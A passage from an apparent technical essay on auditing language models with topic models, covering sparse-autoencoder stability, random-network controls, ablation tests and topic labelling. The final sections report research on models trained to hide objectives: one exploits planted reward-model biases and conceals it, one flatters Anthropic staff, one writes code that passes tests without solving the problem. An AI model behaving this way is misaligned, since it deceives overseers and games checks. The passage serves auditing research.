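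Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that high consistency is achievable with suitable training. They averaged the similarity of all matched latents instead of counting those above a threshold. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs and counted how often each latent reappeared. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared three seeds at several values of k. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, also checked whether the same latents were active on the same tokens. These are the main results for TopK SAEs:

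| Study | Model | Latents | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Shared by both directions | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Shared by both directions | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average similarity of matched latents | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Reappear in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
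| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, k = 64 | 8,192 | Reappear in both other runs | 64% |
| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 4,096 | Average similarity of matched latents | 0.81 |
| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 4,096 | Overlap between latents active on an input | 0.40 |

The figures conflict less than they seem to. The average similarity can be 0.80 even if a large minority of latents match badly, and Paulo and Belrose's definition is stricter than the others because it requires both directions to match.

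Nelson and colleagues' last figure matters most for topic models, because LDA's input is a record of which latents were active. Their SAEs activate 40 latents on each token, so a Jaccard overlap of 0.40 means that two SAEs share about 23 of the 40, even after matching. Two auditors who each trained an SAE on the same model would therefore give LDA quite different traces of the same prompts. If both used the same published SAE, this difference would disappear, but their topics would still depend on that SAE's seed.

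Rare latents are the least consistent. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, matched latents that were active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents are rarer and more often respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their rarity. This suggests that the instability matters less for understanding the model's ordinary behaviour, but it may still matter to an auditor looking for a rare behaviour.

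Some of the instability looks like the non-uniqueness in the three-component example. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents rarely reappear individually, but together they span much the same region of the activation space in every run. Each SAE seems to divide that region differently. They reproduced this in artificial data, where 20 of 100 true directions lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, while latents from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. An auditor could report the region as a unit even when its individual latents change.

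More training reduces instability but doesn't eliminate it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens. Changing the type of SAE also helps. Standard SAEs had 76–81% stable latents and less than 1% unstable ones, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately than TopK SAEs with similar numbers of active latents.

Another option is to pool latents from several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues kept the pooled latents most likely to reappear and briefly trained a new SAE starting from them. The new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed the activations almost as well.

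Nelson and colleagues raised the overlap between active latents from 0.40 to 0.63 on Pythia-160M by letting latents take negative values. Their more elaborate encoder made the SAEs almost perfectly consistent on artificial data but reduced the overlap to 0.38 on Pythia-160M. In their theory, an SAE is nearly unique under certain conditions, one of which is that no two latents are always active together. LDA has the same limitation with functions that always run together.

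Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single one. Their classifier used six simple statistics and ranked a stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time. The most predictive statistic was how close a latent's direction lay to those of other latents in the same SAE. Contrary to their expectations, latents with close neighbors were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. The share of stable latents also varied with k, falling from 64% at k = 64 to 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256, where most latents were hardly ever active.

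### Stable topics can still be wrong

A topic that disappears when only the random start changes may still correspond to a rare function, so it is worth investigating, but it cannot be included in a map of the system's functions yet. Coming back every time is not enough to show that a topic is correct.

Magsarjav and colleagues generated 50 collections of 1,000 documents for each of five kinds of topic, fitted LDA to every collection 50 times, and compared the fitted topics with one another and with the true topics. The fitted topics generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true topics. When the true topics had no words in common, LDA recovered their top ten words almost perfectly, but the complete word distributions of the fitted topics still agreed with one another better than with the true ones. The researchers left α and β at the software's defaults instead of using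 the values that generated the data, which may account for part of the gap.

Stability can still be evidence about the model, because stable latents seem to depend on structure that the model learned in training. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well, so good descriptions alone don't show that latents depend on learned structure.

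Topics that come back may reflect the choice of inputs more than how functions are divided inside the model. If the French prompts in a collection are all recipes, LDA may put the neurons for French and for cooking in one topic from every random start and on every random half of the collection. Adding more prompts from the same source will only make that topic more stable.

A useful repetition therefore changes the source of the prompts as well as the sample. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, most members of the standing committees differed between exam questions and web text.

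## Does a topic correspond to a part that does the work?

LDA groups components that tend to be active in the same traces. Components can be active together because they share a function, because something else activates them all, or because the inputs share a subject. Only in the first case is the group a functional unit. Suppose a1 and a2 are active in exactly the same traces:

| Why a1 and a2 are active together | Effect of removing a1 | Effect of removing a2 |
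|---|---|---|
| Shared function: function A needs both | A fails | A fails |
| Shared cause: one signal activates both, but only a1 contributes to A | A fails | A still works |
| Shared subject: a1 handles French, a2 handles cooking terms, and every French prompt is a recipe | French gets worse | Cooking terms get worse |

The counts are the same in all three cases, so LDA gives the same topic. French prompts about football would reveal the third case, because a1 would then be active without a2. But if one signal always activates both components, no inputs will separate them, and the auditor has to intervene. The Delta-LDA experiments had a list of known bugs to compare topics with, but an ordinary language model comes with no such list.

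### Repeating the analysis on a random network

With little effort and no intervention, an auditor can repeat the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. That network has learned nothing, so if its topics are just as good, the original topics are not evidence of learned functions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had run many tests without correcting for the number of tests.

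A random network can produce readable topics because it still responds to its input. Two prompts about football share words, so they activate some of the same neurons whatever the weights are.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several random versions. One had all its weights replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, another kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), and a third was the model before any training. As a further control, they gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that the same token had no consistent representation at the input.

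A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated them. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models.

Heap and colleagues suggest one reason. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are non-zero and each column of D is a direction. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives (WD)z, which combines different directions using the same sparse z. An SAE could therefore recover z even though W is untrained. They also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which explanation matters more.

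The trained model did differ from the random versions on one measure. In its later layers, latents responded to a wider range of tokens, while latents from the random versions mostly responded to only one or a few. An auditor should therefore be suspicious of a topic that a short list of tokens could replace. Heap and colleagues claim only that good average scores for descriptions don't show that SAEs learn something extra from trained models.

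Zheng and colleagues use latents as the words for LDA, while Girrbach and Akata treat each latent as a "topic atom" and merge similar ones into broader topics with K-means. If a random network gives latents with good descriptions, either method could turn those latents into readable topics.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. The analyst chooses a score T, such as how well the topics predict the task, and calculates it for the real network and for B random ones:

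$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{random networks with }T\ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, and if two do, it rises to 3/21, or 0.14. An auditor who tests 50 topics separately at the 5% level should expect two or three to pass by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by 50, to 0.001, which requires at least 999 random networks. These networks need no training, so most of the effort goes into recording their traces.

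The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. In BERT, an early language model, probes at every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but the test could not distinguish their accuracy at any layer from that of probes on 100 random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. For the locations of places, probes on the last layers of Pythia-160M clearly beat those on random copies, although the token embeddings already held much of the information.

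The choice of random network determines what the test shows. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising everything else shows whether a topic was already present in the embeddings. Randomly rotating a layer's activations preserves their information but mixes the neurons together, so it tests whether single neurons are sensible components to record. A topic that beats all these controls depends on something the model learned. Its components may still share only a cause or a subject, because a trained network can learn to respond to recipes without using that response for anything.

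### Randomising the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE but did not change the language model. They set either the directions that determine when latents are active or the directions that latents add to the reconstruction to random values, and kept them fixed. In a milder version, each direction added to the reconstruction could change, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

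These restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. This is weaker evidence against ordinary SAEs than it seems, because the closest matches for descriptions and editing came from the mild version. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 0.6 times its length. With fully fixed directions, the editing scores fell to about 0.6.

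Even 0.6 is surprisingly high for an intervention test. A causal edit might swap some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still associates it with the French language. A trained mask chooses which latents to swap. Because there are tens of thousands to choose from, training can probably find a combination that works even if no single latent means much. If an auditor searches for components that pass a test, the fact that they pass it is weak evidence that they form a unit.

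Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much rarer than others. Three of the four kinds of SAE reconstructed 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. If LDA used such latents as words, most of the rare directions would have no word of their own.

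### A chip that people understand completely

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors as it started the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers know how this chip works at every level, so the methods' results can be checked against that knowledge.

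One of the methods was non-negative matrix factorization, a close relative of LDA. The researchers fitted six components to the Space Invaders recording, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They then compared the components with 25 known signals inside the chip. One component closely followed the clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

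These matches are real, but they reveal little about how the chip computes. The clock is a shared cause that makes transistors all over the chip switch together, whatever they are calculating. The six components don't identify the circuits that add numbers, decode instructions or store values. An auditor could correctly label the third component "reading and writing memory" and still not know what the chip did with the data.

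Jonas and Kording point out that the recordings covered only the start of each game, that the method is linear while transistors are not, and that it ignores how small circuits are nested within larger ones. The choice of component probably mattered too, because Donkey Kong and Pitfall run on the same transistors and differ in the program in memory. SmallWiki's generic methods posed the same difficulty. Recording the games' own subroutines might have given better results. A language model stores much of what it has learned in its weights, so the chip may be an unusually hard case.

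The researchers also tried intervening. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether each game could draw its first frame:

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors in the second row seem to belong to particular games. Jonas and Kording call that reading "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple operations, such as addition, that happened to matter for only one game. Removing a transistor can show that a game depends on it, but not what the transistor does. Removal also gives the same result for 1,560 transistors with very different functions. Jonas and Kording suggest that the removals would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating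 a single operation. For a language model, this means testing a topic on a narrow behaviour with a graded measure of damage.

### Groups found from activity that change the output

Some groups found from activity alone do affect what a model writes. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, factorized a table A of neuron activations, with a row per neuron and a column per token:

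$$A\approx ZY,\qquad Y\ge 0$$

Each column of Z is a group of neurons, and Y records how strongly each group is present on each token. Entries of Z can be negative, so the method, unlike LDA, can represent a neuron that a function suppresses. The researchers kept only the largest entries in each column, so each group is small.

They found that the groups for the seven days of the week share a core of neurons, and that each day also has neurons of its own. They amplified these neurons in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in each day's logit, the score the model converts into a probability. Amplifying the core raised all seven logits by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. A method that assigned each neuron to only one group could not have included the core in all seven days' groups.

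In a broader test, Shafran and colleagues amplified whole groups while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B continued the phrase "I think that". The groups steered the text towards the intended concept better than SAE latents did, and often as well as directions calculated from labelled examples. They reported each group's best result from 14 combinations of strength and sign, which raises the scores for every method. The results are good evidence that the groups can influence the output, but showing that the model normally relies on them would require removing them.

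*Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026) examined latents from transformers trained on modular arithmetic, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The latents tracked the structure of the task, but removing them had almost no effect once the model performed well. The paper concludes that they capture secondary information, such as counting markers or keeping track of position, while the addition itself takes place across a space of only a few dimensions rather than in individual latents. A topic built from these latents could therefore match the task perfectly without containing any of the components that perform it.

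Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, show how to make a more specific prediction before removing anything. They used the model's weights to calculate which output tokens each latent should make more likely. In the two Gemma 2 models they studied, about a quarter of latents pointed clearly to a set of related tokens. Liu and Deng ablated 100 such latents per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and compared each with a latent of similar size that was active at the same position but had no clear set of tokens.

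The chosen latent changed the logit of its predicted token more than the control did in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the chosen latents and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls. The comparison favours the chosen latents, since nobody predicted that the controls would affect those tokens. Still, unlike a label based only on the texts on which a latent is active, a prediction from the weights is independent of those texts.

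### Neuron community discovery, step by step

Shilov and colleagues built their search for groups of neurons, which they call communities, around intervention tests. It has four steps:

1. **Score each neuron's influence.** At the last token of each prompt, the researchers multiplied a neuron's activation by its slope, which is how fast the log-probability of the model's top prediction changes with that activation. The score is the size of the product, ignoring its sign.

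2. **Connect neurons that are influential together.** The researchers kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of 30 layers, then counted how many of the ten million prompts each pair shared. They connected a pair only if it shared at least five prompts and its count was at least eight standard deviations above what the two neurons' separate frequencies predict.
3. **Find clusters.** A standard algorithm, Leiden, divided the network of connections into groups at six levels of detail. The researchers removed 17 "always on" neurons and kept groups of up to 128.
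4. **Test the groups.** They intervened on a second set of ten million prompts.

In the first step, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.01 scores 0.02, while a neuron with an activation of 0.5 and a slope of 0.4 scores 0.2. Ranking by activation would reverse their order.

The correction in the second step can be strict. If two neurons are each influential on 1% of ten million prompts, they would share about 1,000 of them by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. The pair would need roughly 1,250 shared prompts to qualify.

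The fourth step uses three interventions, each confined to some or all of the layers that contain the group. The researchers again measured damage by KL divergence:

| Test | What the researchers remove in those layers | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | Divergence of at least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | Everything except the "always on" neurons | Divergence of at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the group and the "always on" neurons | Divergence of at most 0.2 |

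The middle test guards against an empty success. If a prediction hardly depended on those layers, almost any group would seem sufficient.

The community for vowels after "an" illustrates the tests. It passed on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended with that article. The researchers then drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an", regardless of whether the community had passed on them, and concentrated on six of its neurons in six layers:

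| Neurons removed in the six layers | Median divergence | Mean change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four "always on" neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial" when the researchers removed the group.

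Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing them along with nearly everything else in their layers. Perhaps some of the other neurons make words like "crucial" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them. An auditor needs evidence from removals like these before calling a topic a functional unit.

### Why removing one component at a time misleads

The six neurons can largely replace one another. Starting with the rest of those layers already off, apart from the "always on" neurons, Shilov and colleagues tried every subset of the six on 100 prompts where the group passed. These are some of the results:

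| Members left active | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can perform most of the task alone, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Other groups are sensitive to the loss of a single neuron. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

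*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reduces the problem to two switches. A and B both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either switch is 1. Removing either switch alone doesn't change the output, because the other still copies the input. Keeping only A, only B, or both preserves the behaviour, so all three explanations pass the sufficiency test, and preferring the smallest still leaves two.

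The auditor can resolve the ambiguity by forcing each switch on in turn. If the input is 0 and the auditor sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation containing only B, because that explanation predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation containing only A. The auditor knows which interventions to try in this example, but finding them is much harder in a large network, where one component may replace another only in certain contexts.

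### Influence and activity

Shilov and colleagues' neuron groups cover 10.3% of held-out prompts. Coverage falls to 8.7% if one group must explain the contribution of at least four layers, and to 3.3% if it must explain that of at least twelve. Groups of at most 16 neurons still cover 6.7%.

An experiment on one million prompts shows how much depends on the first step. The researchers repeated the search with other ways of choosing the five neurons per layer, keeping the same kind of clustering and the same tests:

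| How the researchers chose neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times slope | 9.94% |
| Slope alone | 6.31% |
| Size of activation | 2.72% |
| Size of activation times size of the neuron's output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation relative to the neuron's usual range | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups (the baseline) | 2.91% |

Groups of neurons chosen by activity alone explained slightly fewer prompts than the shuffled groups did. This is the most direct evidence against treating groups of co-active neurons as functional units.

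The baseline is demanding, however, because the researchers built it by swapping neurons within each layer between successful groups from the main method. The shuffled groups therefore still contain influential neurons, but in the wrong combinations. The tests also measure damage to the model's prediction, which favours a method that selects neurons by their effect on that prediction. LDA might also use activity better than this search did, since it could draw on every active neuron at every token instead of five per layer at the last token. Even so, the result gives an auditor good reason not to assume that LDA topics will pass these tests.

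The groups also rarely correspond to topics in the ordinary sense. A language model sorted 5,281 of them into eight classes. Common phrases accounted for 42.3%, the suppression of particular tokens for 19.5%, and formatting for 9.3%. Only 9.0% concerned a subject area, such as football or abstract algebra, and these explained 3.0% of the prompts that the classified groups covered. If this classification is even roughly right, filtering out latents for grammar and formatting, as Zheng and colleagues did, discards many of the functions that pass intervention tests.

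The low share for subjects partly reflects the method, because predicting one next token often depends on grammar or a set phrase. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be wrong or too broad. They list several other limits:

- Scoring and removal both take place at the last token of the prompt, so the method misses groups that work across several positions. In "2+5=", some neurons may read the numbers before others add them.
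- At each level of detail, a neuron can belong to only one group. This can separate neurons that work together.
- The groups depend on the prompts used in the search and on the level of detail.
- Frequent behaviours are easier to find.

LDA avoids the restriction to one group per neuron.

### Putting LDA topics through the same tests

An auditor could combine the two approaches by giving LDA a record of influence instead of activity. Each prompt becomes a document of 150 words, which are the five most influential neurons in each of 30 layers. Running LDA on activity as well, with the same prompts and number of topics, would show how much the change matters.

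LDA gives every component some probability in each topic, so the auditor then has to choose which components to remove for each one. The score from the Delta-LDA study is a better guide to that choice than the probabilities. The auditor should fix the number of components in advance, because removing enough of them will impair almost anything the system does.

Before intervening, the auditor should write down which behaviours the intervention should impair and which it should leave intact. For a topic labelled "addition", it might be expected to impair sums written in digits and in words, but not spelling or French grammar. Testing sums in several formats helps detect a topic that covers addition only in word problems. The auditor should use new prompts and choose them by the behaviour they require, not by how much of the topic appears in their traces. Selecting them by topic share would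 miss cases where the model adds without using the topic's components.

The three interventions then apply as before, while a list of "always on" components stays active. Each intervention needs a comparison with random groups that have as many components in each layer as the topic and are about as active and influential. The experiment that masked standing committees lacked this control. A second comparison, shuffling components between topics as Shilov and colleagues did between communities, tests whether LDA grouped the right components together.

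If removing all the components on a topic's list has an effect, removing smaller groups of them shows which ones can replace one another. If removing them all has no effect, the auditor can't yet rule the topic out, because components outside the list may be compensating. Activating the listed components on prompts that don't normally use them may reveal an effect that removing them did not.

When topics come from long documents, LDA may have grouped components that were active at different points in a prompt, so removing them only at the last token would miss much of what they do. The auditor would have to remove both these components and the random groups at every position, which disturbs the model far more.

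## What can an auditor report on the strength of a topic model?

A topic that passes intervention tests still supports only some of the statements an auditor may want to make. Here are four, ordered from the easiest to support to the hardest:

| Statement | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| These components were active together on these inputs | "Neurons 12 and 40 were both active on 310 of 1,000 prompts" | The traces, and the rule for counting a neuron as active |
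| This group serves function F | "These six neurons favour words that start with a vowel after 'an'" | Interventions, with comparison groups |
| The system has these functions | "The model has separate groups for addition, French and closing brackets" | Interventions for every function on the list |
| The system lacks function G | "No part of the model favours one country's interests" | More than any set of traces can provide |

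Members of the same topic are not necessarily active together. Suppose a1 and a3 appear together in half the traces, a2 and a3 in the other half, and a1 and a2 never appear together. LDA may put all three in one topic because a1 and a2 each appear with a3. The auditor should therefore count shared prompts directly in the traces.

A claim that a group serves function F covers only the behaviours the auditor tested. The group may serve other functions too.

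An auditor can show that a language model can add just by asking it to. A topic model helps to find which components do the adding. A list of functions located this way is useful, but readers will easily mistake it for a complete list and conclude that the system has no other functions.

### Functions that no input triggered

If no input triggers a function, the table of counts can be identical to that of a system without the function. In that case, no choice of K or algorithm can reveal the function.

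Suppose a function runs on a proportion p of inputs, and the auditor draws n inputs independently from the same source. The chance that none of them triggers the function is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$$

For a function used once in 100,000 inputs:

| Inputs recorded | Chance of missing the function entirely | Chance of recording it fewer than five times |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.0% | Almost 100% |
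| 10,000 | 90.5% | Almost 100% |
| 100,000 | 36.8% | 99.6% |
| 300,000 | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 2.9% |

The last column matters because one or two traces are rarely enough to form a topic. Shilov and colleagues connected two neurons only if they shared at least five prompts. By that standard, an auditor with 300,000 prompts would probably record the function but fail to find it, even though a service that answers ten million prompts a day would use it about 100 times a day.

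The calculation also assumes that the auditor's inputs resemble the ones the system will receive in use. If the function depends on something absent from the auditor's source of inputs, p is zero for that source and recording more inputs from it doesn't help.

One of the planted behaviours in *AuditBench* shows how this can happen. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped an automated investigator find this behaviour. Three of those tools read activations from a fixed set of 50 generic prompts, and probably few or none of these came from a user claiming to work at Anthropic.

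The tool that did help made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor using LDA could similarly record traces on prompts the model generates, as well as on prompts from ordinary users.

An auditor can also miss a function within a single trace. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined 50 random tokens from each response by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, looking for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. On one test, this method found the suspicion less often than reading what the model wrote, apparently because the relevant passage was a small part of a response thousands of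 tokens long. If a function is active on ten tokens out of 5,000, a random sample of 50 will miss it about 90% of the time.

An auditor who can reliably recognise G when it runs can report an upper limit on how often it runs, which is a weaker claim than "the system lacks G". If G is not detected on any of 300,000 inputs drawn independently from the same source, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it runs on fewer than about one in 100,000 inputs from that source. For n inputs, the limit is about 3/n. A topic model can't supply this limit by itself, because G can run in some traces without getting its own topic.

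### Who can name a topic?

LDA numbers its topics and leaves the naming to someone else. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether topics make sense to people. (Blei was one of the researchers.) Their word-intrusion test asks people to find a word that doesn't belong. Mayhew (2013), in slides also titled *Reading Tea Leaves*, lists the steps:

1. Pick a topic at random.
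2. Take its five most probable words.
3. Add a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another.
4. Shuffle the six words.
5. Ask someone to spot the intruder.

If the topic has a clear theme, most people should choose the same word as the intruder. Someone guessing at random would find the intruder one time in six. Wu's DRAW RECTANGLE topic would probably do well, since "store" stands out among "shape, rectangle, draw, rectangular, figure". Wu's MAP topic might do worse, because it is harder to tell whether "reset" belongs with "all, map, contain, object, vector".

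Chang and colleagues recruited people online and used the test to compare LDA with two other topic models. They found that models that assign a higher probability to unseen documents may produce less meaningful topics. An auditor who chooses K by statistical fit, as Griffiths and Steyvers did for their journal abstracts, may therefore get topics that are harder to read than those from a worse-fitting model.

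An auditor can adapt the test to latents by showing people six descriptions instead of six words. For unnamed neurons, the auditor would have to show the texts on which each neuron is most active. Every version of the test measures whether a reader sees the items on a list as related, not whether the components do anything together.

People who built a system have an advantage in naming its topics, but even they find it difficult. Hindle, Bird and colleagues (2014), in *Do Topics Make Sense to Managers and Developers?*, ran LDA on 75 requirements documents for the networking parts of a large Microsoft product. They tried six values of K between 5 and 250 and chose 20 because one researcher judged those topics the most distinct and readable. Microsoft staff who worked on the product then labelled topics from their 20 most probable words, taking about two minutes per topic.

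One of the researchers, who had not worked on the product, had already labelled all the topics. Those labels agreed with the staff's in 23 of 46 cases. The staff also disagreed among themselves: for one topic, two of the four published answers were "Not coherent", while the other two said it was related to networking.

Hindle and colleagues also showed each developer charts of how closely their code changes had matched a topic over time. At Microsoft, developers agreed in 11 ratings that the chart matched their memory of the work, disagreed in 7 and were neutral in 3. When the researchers repeated the study with 13 open-source developers, using topics from reports of bugs and requests, the counts were 18, 9 and 10. The researchers worried that some developers might have been "matching noise to noise".

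Some of the open-source topics were readable but did not correspond to anything in the software, because they came from written discussions. One developer recognised a topic about sharing a terminal between users, and said the team had decided to drop that feature. Another topic included a web address that the project had discussed but never used. A topic over latents carries a similar risk, because its name usually comes from descriptions of texts.

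### Language models as labellers and judges

Auditors increasingly leave the naming to language models, which can label thousands of items but may also produce a fluent label for a group whose members have nothing in common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a model to describe activations directly. One part of their natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a few sentences, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those sentences alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account of the work, explains that a description is judged in training by how accurately the activation is rebuilt from it.

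The descriptions can be false in their details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much the training depends on true descriptions. Training normally starts from another model's guesses about what each activation represents. The researchers trained one autoencoder this way on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, and started another from guesses that were deliberately false:

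| | Started from ordinary guesses | Started from false guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations that the reconstruction explains | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible claims about the text after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Almost entirely false descriptions therefore worked nearly as well for reconstruction. One likely reason is that they still correctly quoted the last token, the part of the description that mattered most in other tests. These results may not fully apply to larger models. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the claims Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made about themes were plausible, compared with 24% of its claims about details.

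These results concern descriptions of activations, but an auditor should expect a similar problem with topic names. A name can be useful for finding a topic again and still be wrong about what the topic's components do.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each description mentioned being tested, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. This agreement is good evidence that the judge reads the descriptions correctly, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are right about the model they describe. The researchers investigated that separately by changing the prompts and that model's activations.

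An auditor who uses a language model to name topics should let it answer "no common theme", as two of Microsoft's experts did. The auditor should also include fake topics, made by shuffling components between real ones. If the language model names these just as readily, its names for the real topics are weak evidence that those topics have a common theme.

### What audits with internal tools have achieved

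Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it. *AuditBench* reports that three of the four found the objective.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the model, report that its training data included documents about an invented academic paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that score AI models during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an investigator has to discover why the model behaves oddly, which is harder than noticing a few odd behaviours.

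Later work replaced the human teams with AI agents so that researchers could repeat the exercise. An agent given an SAE could solve the task only if the SAE's training data included the documents about the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have served mainly as an elaborate way of searching the training data. LDA would have the same limitation if an auditor used such an SAE's latents as words.

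Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed even when the incriminating documents were absent from both the autoencoder's training data and the investigation. The result depended on which layer the autoencoder read. Descriptions from an autoencoder placed just before the middle layer mentioned the hidden objective. Those from one placed two-thirds of the way through the model did not, although they often mentioned individual biases. An auditor who runs LDA on a single layer could miss a function for the same reason.

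*AuditBench* offers a broader comparison. An agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. These are some of the overall results:

| Tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| With a tool that has the model continue many different texts | 58.0% |
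| With a tool that has the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| With a tool that supplies the start of many answers | 51.6% |
| With summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| With internal steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's internals. Internal tools helped somewhat on the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly worsened results on models with stronger training against confessing. SAEs gave little benefit overall, though they helped in particular cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16.

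Useful evidence did not always lead to the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The SAE tool highlighted a closely related latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. An auditor given a list of topics would likewise still have to infer the behaviour from it.

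None of *AuditBench*'s 13 sets of tools included a topic model or grouped components into clusters, so these results are only indirect evidence about LDA. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, do use clustering, in a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents at each layer. They cluster the activations to discard the clusters that give poor readings, and don't treat the clusters as functions.

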